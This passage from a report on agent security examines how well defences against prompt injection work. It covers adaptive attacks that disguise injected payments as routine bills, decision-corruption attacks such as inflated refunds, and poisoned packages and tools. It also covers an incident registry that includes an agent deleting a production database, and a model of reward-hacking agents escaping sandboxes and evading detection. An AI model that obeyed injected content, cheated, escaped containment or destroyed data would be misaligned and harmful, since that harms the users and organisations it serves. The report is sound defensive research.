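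*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a defence that uses a model to write the agent's permissions. The attack described the malicious call as routine and already authorised so that this model would allow it. It succeeded less often than the fixed attack, perhaps because the softer wording was less persuasive to the agent. The study used one small model and a single attack template, so it is weak evidence that Progent would withstand a skilled attacker. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

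*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against injections that a model rewrote over six rounds. The model was told only how often its last version had worked. One version that succeeded against PIGuard, a filter, was an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account number in it and no sentence that read like a command to the agent.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Source |
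|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trained model | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, with GPT-4o-mini | Filter | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT, with GPT-4o-mini | Enforced plan, plus checks by a model | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent, with Qwen2.5-7B | Enforced permissions | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

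Enforced controls held up much better than filters, even on the vaguest requests, such as an instruction to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks on these requests succeeded about half the time against the filters, but no more than 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE (which blocks sensitive arguments taken from untrusted text).

But the attacks in the two newer studies were weaker. Nasr and colleagues, who had far more computing power and access to the filter's confidence scores, got past PIGuard 71% of the time, compared with 28% in AutoDojo. None of these studies attacked an enforced control with that much effort. Ma and colleagues also note that they tuned their attacks on Progent and DRIFT against a cheaper supporting model than the one in the final test, so an attacker who tuned against the real set-up might do better.

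Progent can also make agents less useful. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, some of which require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties. Ma and colleagues tested two models on it without any attacks. The models completed 46.7% and 36.7% of tasks with no defence, but fewer than 7% with Progent.

### What "zero successful attacks" covers

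A result of zero successful attacks covers only the attacks that the researchers chose to count. FIDES, for instance, reached zero on AgentDojo after its developers excluded cases that its policies weren't meant to stop. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original tests. One was the altered-document payment mentioned earlier, which CaMeL's developers placed outside their threat model. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, but the benchmark's text matching counted that as an attack.

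Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested a threat that many designs leave out in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In their 90 cases, the attacker corrupts a decision within the agent's existing task instead of giving it a new one. For example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute and to take the refund amount from the order record, which shows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims that the authorised refund is $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a rule about which tools it may use wouldn't block the inflated amount.

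| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent made almost no difference. CaMeL did well because Zhang and colleagues wrote policies that required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. But an agent that settles few disputes also pays few false refunds, so some of CaMeL's improvement may come from the agent doing less.

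A defence that does nothing can appear to stop every attack if it is tested only on old attacks that a recent model already resists, and new test cases can expose this. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack from a selection of existing cases succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% succeeded with CaMeL, and the agent completed 27.5% of the tasks with CaMeL.

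Implementation also affects whether a control works. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to command-line agents and found no measurable security gain from either. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1% under the Progent version. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but a company that builds a control from a published description is also adapting it.

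Perhaps the most important exclusion is malicious or altered tools. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that most general defences, including CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent, assume that the agent's tools are trustworthy. In ROGUE-AI, malicious and altered tools and packages caused more harm than any other kind of hazard, and MCPTox found that models often obey poisoned tool descriptions. A perfect score against injected emails doesn't show that a defence protects against either.

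### Simulating the missing numbers

Since experiments don't supply the number of attempts or the mix of attacks, one option is to assume them. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, did this for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. They treated an incident as a chain of five events: the agent decides to cheat, escapes its sandbox, obtains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and avoids detection. The chance of an incident is the product of the five probabilities:

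*P*(incident) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

The researchers then drew values for the agent's ability and each control's strength from assumed distributions, and simulated 100,000 runs for each of four setups.

| Controls | Simulated runs that end in an incident |
|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 2.5% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1% |
| Strong in all four areas (isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation) | 0.3% |

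The benefit of layered controls follows from the model's inputs, which make later events in the chain less likely when controls are stronger. Strengthening every control therefore has to lower the product of the events' probabilities. Ozer and colleagues varied every coefficient by up to 25% up or down, and layered controls came out best in all 300 trials. But a change of that size can't make a helpful control harmful or useless, so the check could hardly have failed. The check also leaves out ways controls fail together, such as a shared service that gives an agent both a network route and credentials. None of the inputs comes from incident data, and Ozer and colleagues say the percentages apply only within the model.

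## What production records show about incident rates, and what a trial would need

The numbers missing from that simulation would have to come from real use. Someone would need to count the agents in operation and record the harm they cause and the controls they run under. Several groups now collect reports of agent incidents, but these cover only incidents that somebody noticed and made public.

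### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, company advisories, court records and news reports, and merged 115 duplicates. An event qualifies only if it involves something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, so the registry leaves out deepfakes and biased outputs. Each record also needs a retrievable source and a quotation from it that establishes the event. The team set aside 52 leads that had no such source.

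The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. Replit's agent deleted a production database, which counts as real harm, but EchoLeak doesn't count because nobody has documented a customer losing data through it.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed to or by a vendor | 199 | 2 |
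| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm. This share doesn't measure the risk of running an agent, because it depends mostly on how many weaknesses researchers publish. For example, the research site Embrace The Red supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. None of the 75 involved real harm, so leaving them out raises the share of these generative AI records with harm from 24% to 31%.

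Kumar and colleagues also sort the records by attack surface, the part of a system involved in the event. The twelve categories are workplace assistants, coding agents, browser agents, agents that operate a computer's screen, MCP servers, agent frameworks, plugins, multi-agent systems, stored memory, consumer chatbots, autonomous operations, and everything else.

They used this list to check the coverage of one benchmark, InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool results. Its 1,054 cases, made by combining 17 user tools with 62 attacks, cover three of the twelve surfaces: 434 involve workplace assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. All of them involve an attacker, so a good score is no evidence about accidents, which account for nearly half of the registry's cases of real harm.

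### Why the registry can't give an incident rate

The registry has no measure of how much each product is used, so it can't be used to calculate incident rates. A product with twice as many records as another may be more dangerous, but it may also have more customers or attract more researchers. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that none of their counts estimates how often agents fail or how well a control works.

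The evidence on controls is also skewed because companies seldom report when a control works. Suppose an allowlist stops 90 of 100 attempted thefts, and only the ten successful thefts become public. A registry would then contain ten cases in which the allowlist failed and none in which it worked. In practice, a registry would often lack even the failures, since the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't say how any control performed.

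The registry's lower rate of real harm for agents that needed human approval is weak evidence that approval prevents harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 8% of those involving agents that needed approval ended in real harm, compared with 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But 23 of the 25 records in the approval group were disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm. The other two both ended in harm, as did 30 of the 33 comparable records for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the figures for the whole registry for how events became public, the gap shrank to 41% against 45%.

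The labels are also uncertain. One curator assigned them, and the second reviewer could see those choices, so the review doesn't show whether two people working independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

### Attacks in real use

The registry's 110 records of attacks and attempts show that attackers target agents outside the laboratory. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a 2026 review, covers several such attacks, and Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises them.

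In March 2026, an autonomous attack program called hackerbot-claw stole the token used to publish LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. It then published two versions with a backdoor, which stayed online for about three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Neither the download count nor the number of records in the Agent Incident Registry measures how many deployments suffered harm. One organisation may download a package many times, and a download doesn't show that anyone lost data. The registry counts a whole campaign like this as one record.

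Another attacker published fifteen clean versions of an MCP server called postmark-mcp and, once users had come to trust it, added a line of code that sent data out. Pinning only the tool's description could have missed the change, which was in the code. Pinning the whole package would have kept existing users on a clean version until someone approved the new one. But the case doesn't show how many users had pinned the package, or how many such attacks pinning has stopped.

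A control can also help an attacker. A flaw in the coding tool Cursor let attackers alter the agent's environment so that approved commands, such as `git branch`, ran malicious code. Because those commands were on the allowlist, Cursor ran them without asking the user. A trial of a control should therefore be able to detect a rise in incidents as well as a fall.

OWASP's review also counts 57 published security advisories for the workflow tool n8n, 22 for Claude Code and 15 for AutoGPT. These numbers partly reflect how closely people examine each product and how openly its developers report flaws.

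Help Net Security's headline attributes most agent security failures in production to prompt injection. The article's evidence is that OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk. The number of incidents may vary widely between categories, so this doesn't show what share of failures prompt injection caused. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's separate list of risks for language-model applications, published in August, ranked prompt injection first even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it.

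The August list was the first to use incident data as well as practitioners' votes. OWASP's Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 records and found enough detail to classify 6,639. OWASP (2026) describes them as real-world security incidents, but many came from vulnerability databases, which list weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them, so the ranking doesn't show how often each attack happens. The ranking may still be right, because practitioners can reasonably worry about an attack that is rare, damaging and hard to notice.

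### What the surveys measure

A survey can at least show what share of organisations had an incident, because it also counts those that had none. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January, according to its press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Token Security, which sells security products for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

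Five days before that release, the Alliance announced a similar survey, paid for by Zenity, another agent-security company. In that survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of 445 respondents reported an incident in the past year. The gap between 47% and 65% is far too large to be due to chance in random samples of this size. Agents may have become more common between the autumn of 2025, when the Zenity survey ran, and January. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of organisation or worded their questions about incidents differently.

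Respondents can report only the incidents they know about. In the Zenity survey, 16% were highly confident that they could detect agent-specific threats. In the Token survey, 82% had discovered agents in their organisation that they hadn't known about. These organisations have probably missed some incidents. Others may have counted minor ones, because neither press release defines "incident".

Even if the 65% figure were perfectly accurate, it wouldn't give the incident rate per agent without a count of how many agents each organisation runs. Suppose every organisation runs the same number of agents and incidents occur independently. Then 65% of organisations would have an incident in a year if each ran ten agents with an annual rate of about 10% per agent, or if each ran a thousand agents with a rate of about 0.1%.

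The press releases also report how common some controls are. In the Token survey, 66% of respondents said they had clear guardrails defining what agents may do, but only 11% said their organisation automatically blocks an agent that exceeds its scope. Neither release compares the incident rates of organisations with and without a given control.

### What the government guidance rests on

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends many of the controls in this report, including least privilege, isolation, short-lived credentials and an approved list of tools and versions. It also recommends requiring human approval for actions that could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network, and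 using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

The agencies support this advice with invented scenarios and established security frameworks. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The scenario shows why excessive permissions are dangerous, but the guidance gives no incident counts or measurements of how much any control reduces harm.

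The agencies write that current tests only partly reflect real conditions and can miss critical problems, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Their advice is still sensible, because an organisation choosing permissions today can't wait for a trial, and least privilege has a long record in other software. But the six agencies reasoned together from the same principles, so their joint document doesn't count as six independent findings.

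### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these registries, reviews, surveys or guidance documents compares incident rates in similar real deployments with and without a containment control. A large vendor would have the records to do this and may have done so privately.

Attack tests and reviews of past incidents provide some evidence, but neither measures incident rates in ordinary use. NVIDIA found that egress controls hindered its own professional attackers in a deliberate test. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) classified 52 incidents by the kind of control that could have prevented or reduced each one. Their classification, like the analysis of eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, relies on judgement after the fact and covers only failures.

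Comparing organisations that chose a control with those that didn't would be better, but it could still mislead badly. Suppose half of all companies have experienced security teams and an incident rate of 0.5% a year, while the other half have a rate of 2%. A new sandbox has no effect on incidents, but 80% of the experienced companies buy it and only 20% of the others do. Companies with the sandbox will have an average rate of 0.8%, compared with 1.7% for those without it, so the sandbox will appear to have cut incidents by more than half.

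Researchers can try to correct for this by matching each company that has the sandbox with a similar one that doesn't. They would need to match on everything that affects the incident rate, including hard-to-measure factors such as how carefully staff read alerts. Random assignment avoids this problem because on average it gives both groups the same mix of companies.

### A plausible control with a small effect

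Phishing training is a control that seemed obviously useful until researchers ran large randomised trials. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health. The medical centre randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. In four groups, employees who clicked on the link saw a training page. In the fifth, they saw only an error page.

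The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. After adjusting for differences such as which email people received, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The effect was small, but the sample was large enough to rule out chance.

The wording of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, compared with 30.8% for one about a change to the vacation policy. Suppose the centre had trained everyone and had sent the vacation email before the training and the password email afterwards. The click rate would have fallen by 29 points even if the training had done nothing. Some earlier studies found that clicks fell over time but had no untrained group, so their results don't show whether people had learned anything or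 the emails had become easier to spot.

Another large trial with an untrained group found no benefit from training. In Lain and colleagues' *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the employees who fell for a simulated email saw training. Of those who clicked on two or more emails, 801 were in the training group and 647 were in the untrained group.

Few employees at UC San Diego Health took in the training, which partly explains the result. Only employees who clicked saw the training page, more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. Companies that choose to install a sandbox may also have been more careful to begin with.

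The trial shows that a sensible mechanism and widespread adoption are poor guides to the size of an effect. A sandbox could still have a larger effect than the training did, because training works only if people pay attention to it, while a sandbox restricts the agent regardless.

The trial measured clicks on harmless emails, not break-ins. An attacker may need only one employee to click, and 56% of the employees clicked at least once in eight months. A small fall in clicks could therefore leave the number of break-ins almost unchanged.

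### Designing a trial for agents

A company that sells a coding agent could run a trial to test whether a strict egress allowlist reduces incidents among its customers.

1. The unit is a deployment, meaning one agent set up for one team. The vendor randomly assigns whole customer companies, not single teams. Teams in a company share code and credentials, so a theft through an unprotected agent could harm a protected team next door.
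2. Half of the companies get an allowlist that users can't waive. The rest keep their current settings. The vendor changes nothing else and records every exception that administrators add to the list, because a list with hundreds of exceptions is a different control.
3. The main outcome is a confirmed incident in which private data reached someone not entitled to it. Investigators judge each case without knowing which group the company is in. They record blocked attempts separately.
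4. The trial runs for a year. The vendor counts the tasks each agent performs and the outside documents it reads, as well as the number of deployments.
5. The vendor analyses every company in the group to which it was assigned, even if the company later switches the allowlist off.

The task counts matter because a control can reduce incidents by making the agent less useful. If the allowlist blocks so many websites that developers use the agent half as often, incidents per deployment may halve while incidents per task stay the same. Both rates are useful, but only a fall in incidents per task would suggest that each task has become safer.

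The vendor should also count something the allowlist can't affect, such as accidental deletions of local files. If companies with the allowlist also report far fewer of those than companies without it, the two groups probably differ in some other way, such as how they use the agent or how they report problems.

Detection is harder to get right, because many controls also make incidents easier to notice. An egress proxy, for instance, logs where data went. Suppose the allowlist cuts the annual rate of thefts from 1% to 0.5%, but staff notice 80% of thefts with the proxy's log and 40% without it. Both groups will then report a rate of 0.4%, and the allowlist will appear to have had no effect. The vendor therefore needs to install the same logging in both groups and block traffic in only one.

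### How many deployments the trial needs

Let *p*₁ be the annual incident rate without the control and *p*₂ the rate with it. A standard approximation for the number of deployments needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the control has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

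For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the term in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875, and the squared difference is 0.000025. Their ratio is 595, and multiplying it by about 7.85 gives roughly 4,700 deployments per group. The table gives the result for other rates.

| Annual rate without the control | Annual rate with it | Deployments per group | Expected incidents in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
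| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 70 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,100 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 | 2,800 |

A trial needs about 70 incidents to detect a halving of the incident rate, however common incidents are. If incidents are ten times rarer, the trial needs ten times as many deployments. A control that removes 90% of incidents is much easier to study because the trial needs only about 12 expected incidents, although the formula is rough at numbers that small. If a control's relative effect were only about as large as that of phishing training, even a very large vendor might not have enough customers to run the trial.

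These figures assume that investigators find every incident and that incidents are independent. If investigators find only half the incidents in each group, the observed rates in the first row become 0.5% and 0.25%, and the trial needs about 9,400 deployments per group.

Deployments in the same company also tend to have similar outcomes, because they share settings, staff and attackers. When each company has *m* deployments, the required number of deployments is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how similar outcomes within a company are. With 50 deployments per company and a *ρ* of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. The trial in the first row would then need about 9,200 deployments, or roughly 185 companies, per group. A poisoned package such as LiteLLM could hit many companies on the same day, which would make the results even less certain.

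### What zero incidents can show

A vendor might skip the comparison and point out that none of its customers with the control has had an incident. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each deployment has a probability *p* of an incident during the year, and incidents are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* deployments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

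(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The rate could therefore be as high as about 3/*n*. With no incidents in 500 deployments, it could still be 0.6% a year. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 deployments with no incidents.

Evaluators also have to compare a clean record with the incident rate expected without the control. If that rate were 0.5% per deployment, a group of 500 deployments without the control would still have about an 8% chance of having no incidents. If staff notice only half of all incidents, the upper limit on the true rate doubles from about 3/*n* to about 6/*n*, where *n* is the number of deployments.

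### Staggered rollouts

Few vendors would want to withhold a promising control from half their customers for a year, but they could introduce it in stages, in random order. For example, a vendor could divide its customers into twelve groups and switch on the allowlist for one more group each month. Within each month, it would compare the groups that have the allowlist with those still waiting.

The comparison takes place within the same month, so both sides face the same attackers and use the same model. This is essential for agents because models have become so much harder to hijack since 2025 that almost any control introduced since then could appear to work in a before-and-after comparison. The method can still overstate a control's lasting effect, because attackers may take a few months to adapt.

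The government guidance already recommends introducing agents in phases, with more access and independence at each stage. An organisation that follows this advice could randomise which teams move to the next stage first, with little extra effort. A single organisation would rarely have enough incidents to reach a conclusion, but several could agree on definitions and combine their results.

A rollout without random assignment is harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode reached business accounts months before personal ones, but the two groups use ChatGPT differently, and each customer decides whether to turn the mode on. A vendor could address the second problem by inviting a random selection of customers and comparing everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with everyone else. This would require a much larger trial. If only a fifth of those invited turn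 on a control that halves their risk, the average rate in the invited group falls from 1% to 0.9%, and detecting that difference takes about 148,000 deployments per group.

### Decoy secrets and simulated attacks

Researchers could get answers sooner by measuring an event more common than confirmed incidents, such as attempts to use a fake password or access key placed among the files each agent can read. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use this credential, so the service that issued it can raise an alert when someone tries. The alert comes from outside the customer's systems and works the same way in both groups, which removes much of the problem of unequal detection.

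A decoy key detects theft only when someone tries to use the key. It won't reveal a stolen key that is never used, a deleted database, a false summary, or an attacker who wanted the customer list and ignored the keys. The agent may also find the key and try it while looking for a way to finish a task, so investigators need to check where each attempt came from.

The vendor could also send harmless attacks, as UC San Diego Health did with its emails. With the customers' agreement, it could plant an instruction for the agent to send a meaningless marker to a test server. If the attack succeeds in 10% of attempts without a control and 5% with it, about 430 attempts per group are enough to detect the difference. But if the model resists 99.9% of attempts without the control, detecting a halving of the success rate would again take about 47,000 attempts per group, though the vendor could make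 several attempts on each deployment.

The result would depend largely on which attacks are used. An allowlist will stop every marker bound for an unapproved server, so the test should also include attacks that send data through an approved service, as in the theft of files from Claude Cowork. Like a benchmark, the test would still measure the effect per attempt, but on agents with their real tools, settings and permissions.

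### Insurance claims

Insurers could supply the denominator that public registries lack, because they know how many policyholders made no claim. They also record the size of each loss, which matters because a count of incidents gives a leaked test file the same weight as a destroyed database. An insurer that asked all its customers how many agents they run and which controls they use could compare claims across thousands of companies.

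Insurance claims would omit incidents that nobody noticed, losses too small to claim, and losses the policy didn't cover. An insurer might also record a theft through an agent as an ordinary data breach unless its claims form included a question about agents. Customers may overstate their controls to get a lower premium, so the insurer would need to check at least a sample of them.

Experienced security teams would still confound the comparison, since companies that have them are the most likely to have the controls. An insurer could address this by offering a control free to a random half of its customers at renewal, then comparing claims from everyone who was offered it with those from everyone who wasn't.
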